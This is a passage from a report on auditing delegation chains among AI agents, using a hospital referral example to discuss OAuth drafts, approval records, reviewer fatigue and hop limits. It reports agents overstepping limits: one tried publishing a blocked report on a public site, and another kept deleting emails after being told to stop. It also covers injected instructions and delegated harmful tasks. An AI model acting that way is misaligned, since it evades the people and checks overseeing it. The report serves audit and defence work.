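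By the same reasoning, a delegation_chain record would protect against this thief if the recipient required the delegating agent's signature. It would protect less well against a dishonest server, which could reuse an old record because the signatures do not cover the principal.

Co-signing does not help if the thief does not change the recorded parent. Records-agent did hand work to lab-agent at 09:57, so anyone holding lab-agent's key can act on that handover until the permission expires. Short-lived tokens and quick cancellation of keys defend against this.

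### What signatures leave open

Every signature in the referral could be valid even if lab-agent fetched fifteen years of results for a letter that needed one year. Some of the designs can limit the damage by letting a record carry a policy that restricts lab-agent to recent results, but somebody has to write that policy before the work starts.

Signatures do not reveal an injected instruction either. Records-agent would sign the handover with its own key, because its software would treat the handover as part of its task. The signatures might even make the record more misleading, since a reader could take them as evidence that dr-rao wanted the results. Prasad and colleagues put the safety of agents' tasks outside the scope of their proposal.

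The third gap is that signed records can be incomplete. If records-agent also sent the patient's history to another agent using an old API key, no token exchange took place and there was nothing to sign. A flag showing that every visible agent has a receipt does not help, because that agent is not visible. Liu and colleagues limit version 00 to chains that run in a single line, so it does not describe work that splits between two agents and comes back together. The searches of the ledger for parallel branches and of each service's own log are therefore still necessary even when every hop is signed.

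### Drafts and deployed systems

The four OAuth designs are all individual proposals, which no IETF working group has adopted.

| Design | Current version | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| delegation_chain | 00, June 2026 | 8 December 2026 |
| Actor-chain profiles | 01, June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| Actor receipts | 00, July 2026 | 5 January 2027 |
| Actor-signed proofs | 00, July 2026 | 5 January 2027 |

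The products hospitals can buy today use token exchange, in which the server signs the whole token and so attests to everything in it. Going by Okta's description, its agent-to-agent connections are a more complete version of this, recording several agents in order. In Prasad and colleagues' terms, this is declared evidence. It is adequate if the auditor trusts the hospital's server and can read its log, but weak if the server or its administrators are under suspicion.

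A vendor that advertises signed hops should say which draft and version it follows, and whether its services reject a token when the signatures are missing. The version matters because the formats are still changing. In April 2026, McGuinness used a field called token_id to tie a receipt to its token, and by July the field was called origin_jti. A laboratory that follows the July text would ignore the old field and conclude that the hospital's receipts were not tied to any particular token. It might well reject them, even though the hospital's server had followed the April text correctly.

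## Establishing whether a human was in the loop

If every agent in the referral signed its own hop, an auditor could be confident that records-agent involved lab-agent. But software would have made all of those signatures, so they would not show what dr-rao or anyone else at the hospital did.

"Was a human in the loop?" has no single answer, because people can take part in an agent's work in four ways. They can ask for the work, permit a kind of action in advance, approve a particular action just before it happens, or check it afterwards. Suppose that on 2 March the hospital's privacy officer gave records-agent permission to obtain blood results for any referral. The answers for the read and the letter then differ:

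| Question | The read at 09:58 | The letter at 10:02 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: does the chain start from a person? | Yes, with dr-rao's request at 09:55 | Yes, with the same request |
| Standing authority: did a person permit this kind of action in advance? | Yes, the privacy officer on 2 March | No |
| Prior approval: did a person approve this action before it happened? | No | Yes, dr-rao at 10:02:10 |
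| Later review: did a person check the action afterwards? | No record of it | No record of it |

The sub field in lab-agent's token contains dr-rao, which is evidence only of who originated the request. The privacy officer's name appears nowhere in the token, and the scope would be "labs" whether someone granted that permission deliberately or a developer left it as a default. The sub field is weak evidence even of origin, because a scheduled job's token can also contain dr-rao. The record of dr-rao's request, int-1, is better evidence of who originated it.

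The hospital therefore needs a separate record of each standing grant, showing who made it, which agents and data it covers, and when it expires. One grant can cover thousands of reads, so an auditor should check when a person last decided to renew it.

Dr-rao's approval of the letter doesn't count as a later review of lab-agent's read. The letter may have quoted two blood results, which dr-rao could judge, but the screen did not show that lab-agent had fetched fifteen years of them. A review record should list the reads that the reviewer examined, so that nobody can later claim it covered others.

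Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people set limits for agents in advance, follow their work as it happens, and review results afterwards. Watching live is close to what the EU AI Act means by oversight, but it leaves no record unless the application logs who was watching and whether they could have stopped the agent.

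### What an approval record needs

Approvals belong among the interaction records that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. To be useful as evidence, the record of dr-rao's approval would need roughly these fields:

```
{
  "event_id": "int-2",
  "trace_id": "ref-20931",
  "approver": "dr-rao",
  "authenticated_by": "face check on hospital phone",
  "shown_at": "10:01:20",
  "decided_at": "10:02:10",
  "shown": "screen-int-2 (letter, recipient, attachments)",
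  "decision": "approved",
  "action_hash": "b81f..."
}
```

The approver's name is only as reliable as the sign-in behind it. NIST has noted that people often share passwords with agents, so the agent itself may have pressed dr-rao's approve button. At a conference that Biometric Update covered, Dominic Forrest of iProov said that with only a passkey or password "you have no way of knowing if it was a human that authorized it". iProov has an interest in that view because it sells face recognition and has released an approval specification based on it, but the point holds for any secret that an agent can use on its own.

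Many systems store only the time of the decision. Without the time the request appeared on screen, an auditor can't tell how long the person took to decide.

The record must also preserve what the person saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. At the hospital, "Allow lab-agent to call ReadResults?" would be similarly uninformative. "Read 212 blood results for patient 4471, from 2011 to 2026" would give dr-rao enough detail to object.

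The action hash ties the approval to what happened next. The referral app computes a hash of the letter, recipient and attachments it displayed, and mail-system recomputes it before sending. If referral-agent changes the address after dr-rao has approved the letter, the two hashes differ and mail-system can refuse to send it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper about their company's product, applies the same idea to payments, using the example of a bank transfer to an account that was changed after someone approved the invoice. The check works only if the app computes the hash from the same content it showed on the screen.

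A hospital should record refusals as carefully as approvals. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing the refusal of a single action from the refusal of a whole approach. If dr-rao rejects the letter because it is addressed to the wrong clinic, referral-agent can correct the address and ask again. If dr-rao rejects it because the patient has changed their mind about the referral, any further attempt is a fault.

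Agents often look for another route when one is blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which a coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, before an automated check stopped it. An auditor should therefore check the log entries from the minutes after each refusal. The record should also include unanswered approval requests, with proof that the system did not treat silence as consent.

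### How systems obtain an approval

An agent told to ask before acting may not do so. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A separate system has to hold the action until a person responds.

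**The interaction_required step.** Liu and colleagues' delegation_chain draft makes the authorization server responsible for getting the user's approval. When records-agent asks at 09:57 for a token for lab-agent, the server can return an error called interaction_required, with a web address and a time limit. Records-agent opens the address in the user's browser. The page shows which agent would receive authority, with what permissions, for what purpose, and whether the work would leave the organisation. Meanwhile, records-agent repeats its request, by default no more than once every five seconds, and the server issues the token only after the user has approved.

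Because the server displays the page, a hijacked agent cannot alter the permissions that dr-rao sees. The description of the purpose probably comes from the agent, so dr-rao should trust it less. Liu and colleagues illustrate this step with an agent that the user deals with directly, but records-agent has no access to dr-rao's browser, so it would have to pass the page's address back through referral-agent.

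The server decides when to ask the user for approval. Liu and colleagues advise asking when an agent is new to the user, when an operation is high-risk, and when work crosses into another organisation without a prior agreement. The server may skip the request if the user has granted a standing authorization that covers the case. This advice conflicts for the lab read, because access to sensitive resources counts as high-risk even for an agent the user has authorised before. The draft does not say whether the high-risk rule or the standing authorization takes priority, so the hospital must decide.

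The fields in the resulting record do not show whether a person approved that hop, so the record looks the same whether dr-rao clicked "approve" or the server never asked. Liu and colleagues recommend that servers log every decision to skip asking for approval. An auditor needs that log as well as the log of completed approvals. Dr-rao's approval on the server's page covers only the handover, so lab-agent could still use its new permission to fetch one year of results or fifteen.

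Google's payment protocol, AP2, ties approval much more closely to the action. Its approvals are signed records called mandates. The launch version had intent, cart and payment mandates, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch.

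If the buyer is present, the merchant signs the final basket, and the shopping agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that must not use a language model. The screen shows the purchase, authenticates the buyer (for instance, by fingerprint) and signs both mandates. The mandates are tied to a hash of the merchant's signed basket, so the merchant can detect any later change.

If the person will be absent, they approve "open" mandates in advance. These set limits on the purchase and contain the agent's public key. The agent later assembles a basket and signs the final, "closed" mandates itself. The merchant receives both sets and checks that the purchase stays within the limits. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the merchant can also return an error called unresolved_constraint, which brings the buyer back to approve the exact purchase.

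The signatures therefore distinguish prior approval from standing authority. If the user signed the closed mandate, a person approved that purchase. If an agent signed it, the auditor should find an open mandate behind it and read the limits. However, AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key in place of the user's, in which case the evidence of the user's authorization is the company's own claim.

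AP2 covers only payments, and it doesn't address delegation between shopping agents or record retention. But a hospital could copy the design. Dr-rao could sign an open mandate, valid until the end of a shift, for routine letters to the hospital's own clinics, and mail-system would hold any letter addressed elsewhere until dr-rao approved it.

**The authorization event in HDP.** *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a token for human delegation provenance, which starts with a record of what a person authorised. The record names the person and the session, and states the intent in ordinary language, such as "Prepare a referral for patient 4471". It also lists the sensitivity of the data and whether data may leave the network. The application that issues the token signs the record, and later agents can add hops to the token but can't change the record.

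An HDP token lasts 24 hours by default, which is far too long for one referral. When a task needs wider permissions or a riskier step, the application issues a new token that points to the old one. Dr-rao's approval at 10:02 would be a second token pointing to the one from 09:55. If the hospital wanted two people to approve a disclosure, the second person's token would point to the first person's.

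In the current version, the issuing application makes every signature, so the token contains the referral app's statement that dr-rao approved but no signature from dr-rao. Dalugoda also leaves the application to check actions against the stated intent. The protocol cannot detect when an agent has been tricked into recording a genuine hop under a misleading summary.

| Evidence | interaction_required | AP2 | HDP |
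|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved | The user who answered on the server's page | The holder of the signing key, which may be the agent's provider | The person named in the token |
| How they authenticated | Not in the delegation record | The trusted surface authenticates them | Optional proof-of-humanity credential |
| What they saw | The server's page, if the hospital stores it | The content of the mandate | The stated intent, but not the screen |
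| Link to the action | To the handover only | Hash of the signed basket | Shared session, but no hash of the action |
| A refusal | No field | No signed mandate, so nothing to store | No field |

Whichever design a hospital adopts, it will have to build its own record of refusals.

### How carefully people approve

A complete record shows that dr-rao pressed the button and what was on the screen, but dr-rao may not have read it. Several recent experiments measured how often people notice planted faults.

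Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to use its coding agent, Claude Code, in a study environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, and required 34 of them to approve or refuse every action. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch.

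Two medical studies come closer to dr-rao's situation. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians were shown AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* covers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

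| Study | Who decided | Planted faults | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 14% |
| Yan | 34 members of the public | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | Errors in 4 of 18 drafts | 55% to 65% at most, since the rest went out unedited |
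| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 suggestions | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |

The gap between Yan's result and Anthropic's probably has several causes. Yan's participants read plain descriptions and made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the user's request. Anthropic's testers saw commands, and almost every request in their sessions was harmless. A hospital's approvals will look more like Anthropic's, because most of what its agents ask for will be legitimate. But Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects, and a physician may be more careful with a real patient than they were.

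Testers also became less alert as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it was about to replace most manual approvals in Claude Code with an automated check. However, the design was simple and the sample large.

Yan's participants decided quickly, spending an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or just under 8 seconds each. In the programming study, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

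People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked properly. Programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the missed defects that had a confidence rating. In the study by Biro and colleagues, 75% of the physicians found the AI drafts safe, according to epocrates, but they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. An approver's signed statement that they "reviewed carefully" is therefore weak evidence that they did.

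In everyday use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, and some turn the requests off. In the small user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. Each such click gives the agent standing authority instead of approving one action. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. If the hospital's platform offers an "Always Allow" button, the record should show when dr-rao clicked it and list everything that has run under it since.

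NIST's Ryan Galluzzo has warned that policies for agents must avoid "consent exhaustion", in which people receive so many requests that they stop considering them. A hospital can measure whether its staff have stopped considering requests for this reason.

### Testing 400 approvals

Suppose the hospital responds to a complaint about the lab read by making dr-rao approve every read by every agent. In one eight-hour shift, dr-rao receives 400 requests. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so dr-rao could spend at most

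```
28,800 / 400 = 72 seconds
```

on each, even without seeing a single patient. The log shows a median decision time of 3 seconds. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 12 words in that time, and the requests are about 60 words long. Dr-rao cannot have read most of them.

A short decision time is good evidence that nobody read the request, unless there is an innocent explanation. Dr-rao might, for example, have read ten requests together on a summary screen and then clicked through them. A long decision time shows only that someone could have read the request, because it may have sat on the screen while the physician took a phone call.

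An auditor can combine several tests:

| Test | What to compare | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Time from display to decision, and length of the text | A median of 3 seconds for 60 words |
| Change over the shift | Times and refusals in the first and last hours | Both fall steadily |
| Refusal rate | Refusals by agent and type of request | Almost none, even for an agent with known errors |
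| Presence | Approval times, staff rota and sign-ins | An approval while dr-rao was off duty |
| Match | Hash and time of the approval, and of the action | The letter changed, or went out first |
| After a refusal | Later actions with the same trace identifier | Another agent fetched the same data |
| Planted requests | Share of deliberately faulty requests refused | Most got through |

Dr-rao refused 7 of the 400 requests, or just under 2%. A rate that low might mean that the agents rarely make mistakes or that dr-rao rarely looks at the requests. Planting requests that should be refused can help distinguish the two. If 20 of the 400 were plants and dr-rao refused 3 of them, the catch rate was 15%. With so few plants, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, but even 38% is too low for a control meant to protect patients.

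Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did nothing. A hospital that plants requests should likewise make sure that approving them triggers no action, and it should use fictional patients. The faults should resemble real ones, such as the wrong clinic or far too many years of results, and some of the requests should come late in the shift, when people are tired. The hospital should tell staff that it runs these tests, but not which requests are planted. Afterwards it has to label the planted requests in the audit trail so that nobody mistakes their approvals for real ones.

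The tests can also make approvers temporarily more alert. In the programming study, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the extra alertness seems to fade quickly. A catch rate measured in a week with many tests may therefore overstate how alert staff are the rest of the year.

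### The case for fewer approvals

If people stop paying attention to approval requests, the obvious remedy is to ask less often, at points where a person can make a real difference. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of the rejected plans surely reflect changes of mind rather than safety checks, but the rejections show that people engage with plans. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised an agent tended to follow its chosen path passively, but they almost always examined its actions when it explicitly asked, for example before placing an order.

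*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) looks at 15 production systems that pause for approval and finds that most still do so for each command or call. Some alternatives group related actions into one decision, or ask only when an agent tries to leave a restricted environment.

Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, software that judges each action and blocks the risky ones. In the experiment, it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the human tester had approved. People blocked only 6 that the classifier would have allowed. The classifier has been the default for new sessions on most Claude Code subscription plans since August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

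If the agent asks for approval less often, most of its actions happen without anyone seeing them. If dr-rao approves only letters, nobody looks at the lab reads, and a later review cannot undo a disclosure of patient data. A classifier may check the reads better than a tired physician would, but it is not a human in the loop, and the record must not attribute its decisions to dr-rao. The approver field should name the classifier and its version.

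Rules written in advance are not a reliable substitute for deciding on each action either. Yan asked 35 participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which sent the decisions back to them one at a time, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action separately. Yan recruited some of the 35 later than the other participants, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Still, a hospital should not assume that standing rules protect patients just because staff wrote them.

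Better-placed approvals can let the approver see some of the actions they would otherwise miss. In the referral, referral-agent could request the first approval at 09:55 by showing dr-rao a plan to fetch the patient's history, get the last year's blood results through lab-agent, and draft a letter. Dr-rao would already be thinking about the patient, and a single decision would cover the lab read before it happened. Dr-rao might well ask why a referral needs blood results at all.

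Agents choose their helpers and tools as they go, so the plan will sometimes be wrong. The authorization server would need a copy of the approved plan and have to send an interaction_required error when an agent departed from it, for instance by asking for fifteen years of results instead of one. Dr-rao would then see a few requests a day, each about something unexpected. The auditor could compare lab-system's log with the plan and treat any read that was outside the plan and had no fresh approval as a finding.

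## Counting hops and setting a limit

The plan that dr-rao approves at 09:55 could also cap how many times the agents pass the work on. The hospital first has to decide what counts as a hop, because the 09:58 read can be two, three or four hops from dr-rao depending on the definition.

| Transfer | Between agents only | Counting the physician's request | Counting the call to the service too |
|---|---|---|---|
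| dr-rao to referral-agent | | 1 | 1 |
| referral-agent to records-agent | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| records-agent to lab-agent | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| lab-agent to lab-system | | | 4 |

Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the user's grant to the first agent gets its own record. Their full sample token for a user and three agents contains two records, but their table of fields implies a third, for the grant. This affects their recommended maximum of five hops, which allows six agents in a row if only handovers between agents count and five if the grant counts too.

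### A rule the hospital can write down

The hospital could adopt this wording:

The hop count of an action is the number of times authority passed from one party to the next, from the person's request to the party that carried out the action. A call to a service is a hop only if the service then acts for the person elsewhere. Renewing a token, narrowing it, or having another organisation's server reissue it is not a hop. If a record is missing, the count should be reported as "at least" the number found.

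Under this rule the lab read has three hops. McGuinness would also count three, since he defines depth as the number of act objects in the token after the server has added the new actor. Dalugoda would too, because his HDP tokens hold one numbered entry per agent, starting at 1, and reserve 0 for the human's authorisation.

Each action has its own hop count, and different actions in one task will have different counts. The letter that referral-agent sent at 10:02 is one hop from dr-rao, but lab-agent, three hops away, fetched some of the information in it. A low count therefore does not mean that few agents shaped the result. If a timer started the work under svc-clinical, the hops are counted the same way, but the record should note that the chain starts from an account, not a person.

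For tokens with nested act claims, a short program can do the counting:

```
levels = 0
hops = 0
previous = none
node = token.act
while node exists:
    levels = levels + 1
    actor = (node.iss, or token.iss if absent; node.sub)
    if actor differs from previous:
        hops = hops + 1
    previous = actor
    node = node.act
report hops and levels
```

For the token that lab-agent showed to lab-system, it visits lab-agent, records-agent and referral-agent and reports three hops and three levels. For a token with no act claim, it reports zero. That could mean either that dr-rao acted in person or that an agent impersonated dr-rao, so the auditor should write "unknown" until another log shows which.

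Comparing an actor with the previous one handles the case Binula raised on the OAuth list, in which one agent exchanged its token twice and appeared twice in the chain. The program reports one hop and two levels. McGuinness lets a server keep a single entry here, so two servers that handle the same work correctly can produce different numbers of levels, but the number of hops will be the same.

The program merges only neighbouring repeats, so it counts an agent again when that agent reappears after others have acted. For the sequence A, B, C, D, A, E, given by Prasad and colleagues, it counts six hops. However, if all the copies of lab-agent share one name, merging leaves handovers between copies out of the count.

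### What distorts the count

| What happened | Effect on the count | Where to find the right number |
|---|---|---|
| An agent left out its actor token and impersonated dr-rao | Too low | The authorization server's log |
| One agent exchanged its token twice | Too many levels | The program above |
| The token holds a reference instead of the chain | Nothing to count | The stored chain |
| The server hid earlier agents on purpose | Too low | The server's records |
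| The work crossed into another organisation | May restart from zero | Both organisations' logs |
| A person approved again and the system issued a new token | May restart from zero | The link to the earlier token |

Liu and colleagues offer the reference as an option to keep tokens small. The token contains only an address, and the full chain stays on the authorization server. Lab-system has to fetch the chain before it can count the hops. The address may no longer work six months later, so the hospital should save a copy of the chain with the record of the read.

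A hop count can miss much more when a request crosses between organisations. When the outside laboratory's server replaced dr-rao with hospital-user-8812 and dropped the agents, its token showed no hops, although the request had already made three. If the laboratory then used two agents of its own, its log would show two hops and the hospital's would show three. Neither organisation would have the true count of five, which is the sum of the two because the rule above does not count the reissued token as a hop.

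Fresh approvals have a similar effect in Dalugoda's design. Hop numbering restarts with each new token, so a task that has used up its permitted hops can continue. An auditor could reasonably report both the hops since the original request and the hops since a person last made a decision. The total shows how much of the record needs checking, while the count since the last decision is a better guide to how far the action was from anyone's judgement.

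### Who enforces the limit

Under Liu and colleagues' proposal, the authorization server must refuse an exchange that would exceed its maximum chain length. Lab-system should also refuse any token whose chain is longer than its own maximum, even if every signature is valid. The server's check prevents the token from being issued, and lab-system's check protects it against a misconfigured server or a partner with a laxer limit. The two maximums should match, because if the server allows five hops and lab-system accepts three, the agents may do most of the work and fail at the last step. With ordinary act claims, the "informational only" rule leaves enforcing the limit to the authorization server, which can refuse the exchange.

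McGuinness requires a maximum chain depth but lets each organisation choose the number. He also forbids servers to shorten a chain to fit the limit, since one could otherwise cut six names from a chain of ten agents to meet a limit of four. He advises systems that work across organisations to accept a depth of at least four, which he calls enough for a user, an orchestrator, an agent and a tool. By his own rule that chain has a depth of three, because the user is not an actor. Four is still a sensible minimum, but the example shows how easy it is to count the user by mistake.

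Refusals for exceeding the hop limit are also awkward to find in a log because the error codes vary. McGuinness uses invalid_request, and Prasad and colleagues use invalid_grant, which also covers expired tokens and failed proofs. Liu and colleagues use invalid_grant in one passage and define a separate code, delegation_depth_exceeded, in another. An auditor counting how often agents hit the limit should search for all three codes and read the error descriptions.

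The older model for such limits is X.509, the format of the certificates that browsers use to check websites. A certificate authority can create subordinate authorities, which can create others. Its certificate may state a path length, the maximum number of further authorities between it and the final certificate. An authority with a path length of zero can certify websites but not create more authorities. Counted this way, the lab read has a length of two, because referral-agent and records-agent passed authority on and lab-agent, at the end, did not. The limit is part of the signed certificate, so a subordinate can set a lower limit for the authorities below it but cannot raise its own.

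*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. The person's system signs a first block containing the maximum depth, which is three by default, and each delegation adds a block. In a test with the maximum set to one, Prakash attempted a second delegation 100 times. The protocol rejected every attempt, while ordinary signed JWTs stopped none because they have no field for depth. Prakash designed both the protocol and the attacks, but the result is unsurprising.

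| Design | What it counts | The 09:58 read | Default or recommended limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Records of handovers | 2, or 3 with the user's grant | 5 |
| McGuinness | Act objects | 3 | Set locally, at least 4 across organisations |
| Prasad and colleagues | Agents that have acted towards another party | 3 | 10 |
| Prakash | Delegation blocks after the first block | 2 | 3 |
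| Dalugoda | Numbered agent entries | 3 | Optional, no default |
| X.509 | Authorities between the issuer and the final certificate | 2 | Optional, no default |

A hop limit changes meaning when a hospital copies it from one design into another. A limit of three allows four agents in a row under Prakash's protocol and three under McGuinness's profile. The limits also look like rough judgements. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a February forerunner of the June proposal, recommended a default of ten but used five in a sample policy.

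Agent software can also limit delegation depth itself. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, removes an agent's delegation tools when the agent reaches the maximum depth, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). The framework in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) stops at three levels by default. These limits matter because sub-agents that share their parent's token never appear in an act claim, so the authorization server cannot count them.

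### Token size

A signed record of each hop takes up space, and an agent normally sends its token in a web request header. Liu and colleagues estimate 500 to 1,000 bytes for each record. At their default maximum of five hops, that comes to:

```
5 x   500 = 2,500 bytes
5 x 1,000 = 5,000 bytes
```

Many proxies, the machines that relay web requests, reject headers above about 8 KB by default. Five records appear to fit, but a JWT's encoding turns every three bytes into four characters. If the estimate describes the records before encoding, the larger figure grows to about 6,700 bytes, leaving roughly 1,500 for the rest of the token. Ten records of that size would not fit, so a hospital that wants a limit of ten would need smaller records or a reference to a stored chain.

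Other formats are more compact. In the Python version, Prakash measured a token at 444 bytes with no delegations and 2,196 bytes with five, or about 350 bytes per delegation. A bare act entry for lab-agent takes about 25 bytes, although real identifiers are longer. Token size is therefore a good reason to limit chains of signed records, but a much weaker reason to limit plain nested names.

### Depth does not limit breadth

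Suppose that referral-agent, every agent it delegates to, and every agent further down may each delegate to four others, and that the limit is five agent-to-agent hops. The number of agents at each level, starting with referral-agent, is:

```
1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365
```

All 1,365 agents comply with the limit. If the physician's request uses up one of the five hops, the last level disappears and the total falls to 341. The ambiguity in Liu and colleagues' draft therefore changes the size of the largest permitted task by a factor of four.

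Agents seldom spread like this today, at least in programming. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) examined 7,244 sessions of Claude Code and Codex in which the agent used at least one tool. Only 7.8% of them created a sub-agent, about three quarters of the rounds that did so created just one, and no sub-agent created another. But the number of agents can grow quickly when a task suits it. In an exploratory run described in *Quine* (2026), an agent had to search 1,000 files in eight turns. It started 10 workers, some of which started 25 more, for a total of 36 sessions. The longest path had only two handovers, so a limit of five hops would not have stopped any of them.

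A limit on how many agents work at the same time does not cap the total either. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) points out that agents can delegate in repeated waves, which raises the total without raising the peak. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, Claude Code allows twenty concurrent sub-agents by default and three layers of nesting, and one mode does not enforce the limit of twenty. Ten waves of twenty would create 200 agents without exceeding that limit.

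The hospital should therefore limit the total number of agents in a task and the number of times the work crosses into another organisation, as well as the depth. For referrals, the limits might be:

| Limit | This referral | Maximum | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hops to any one action | 3 | 4 | The authorization server |
| Agents in the whole task | 3 | 8 | The agent platform, by trace identifier |
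| Crossings into another organisation | 0 | 1 | The authorization server, from the grants it issues |

The platform has to count the agents because it can detect sub-agents that never exchange a token. Crossings from one organisation to another need their own limit because each one splits the logs between the two, and if the hospital cancels a permission, tokens that the other organisation has issued may stay valid. The iss fields inside the act claims are no use for counting crossings because they identify the system that named each agent, which may not be the server that issued the token.

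An agent that reaches a maximum does not have to fail. The server could hold the request and ask dr-rao for approval, and dr-rao would learn that a routine referral now involves nine agents. The policy should state whether an approval resets the hop count. An approval should not reset the total number of agents, or a few quick approvals could let the task grow without limit.

### Does a longer chain mean more risk?

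There is little direct evidence that longer delegation chains fail more often or are easier to attack. No published study appears to compare failure rates or attack success rates in deployed systems at two hops and at five. Laboratory studies cover parts of the question, and most suggest that how agents hand over work matters more than how many times they do.

Some information is lost at the first hop. *EAIR* (2026) followed information through simulated business workflows in which a manager had expressed some uncertainty. The first agent's summary omitted that uncertainty in 137 of 146 cases (94%), so a three-hop limit would not have preserved it. Scope drift, by contrast, stayed between 0 and 3.3% at every hop. If a physician asks for a referral "if the results support it", the first agent could drop that condition too.

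Repeated summarising can also weaken a rule. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), agents passed on constraints that should have blocked an action, such as a missing authorisation. After several rounds of compression, the constraint no longer worked as a block in 97% of cases, and agents took the forbidden action in 32%. Neither failure occurred when the next agent received the constraint in its original structured form. Forbidden actions were more common, at 61% of cases, after handoffs that put off the question of who owned the decision.

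Whether losses build up along a chain depends on the model and on what it receives. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) found no build-up among strong models told to pass a message on faithfully, but a large one among weak models. Later agents in the chains of weak models did not repair mistakes, and an error present at the third hop survived to the sixth in 83% to 100% of chains. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traced most of the loss to agents writing each note from the previous one. On the tasks with the greatest loss, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of it when they wrote notes of the same length from the full record.

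*Harness as a Language* (2026) reports the most extreme example, in which an agent answered an exam question correctly after 69 successive delegations because every agent had passed on the complete history. In an alternative set-up, each agent copied its instructions to the next, and two of the instructions were lost after dozens of delegations. This is one run on one benchmark, but it suggests that depth alone does not cause the loss.

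The security evidence is even thinner. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, gave six models harmful tasks, first alone and then with one agent delegating to another. With delegation, the rate of full completion rose for four models and fell for two. Only the delegating agents were under pressure to perform, so part of the rise may not be due to delegation. The study did not test longer chains. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) used controls to rule out delegation itself as the cause of the harm it observed, and attributed the harm to the weakest model in the system. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), attacks on intermediate results worked only if the corrupted result carried through to the final answer. More agents give an attacker more chances to find a weak one, but that supports limiting the total number of agents at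 least as much as limiting the depth.

Auditing provides a better reason to limit depth. If each handover has an independent 1% chance of leaving an incomplete record, the chance of at least one gap is about 3% for a chain of three hops and 10% for a chain of ten. Someone also has to check every hop, and an investigator may have to question whoever runs each agent. These effects on the audit are predictable, whereas the effect of depth on safety is mostly a guess.

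The hospital can set its limit by counting the hops in a few months of its own ordinary referrals and choosing a number just above the longest legitimate chain. An auditor who finds a chain over the limit can report a breach of the hospital's policy, but should not call a four-hop read riskier than a two-hop one on that basis alone. The handoff studies also support a simpler measure, in which every agent passes on dr-rao's original request along with its own summary, so that lab-agent can compare the two before it fetches fifteen years of results.
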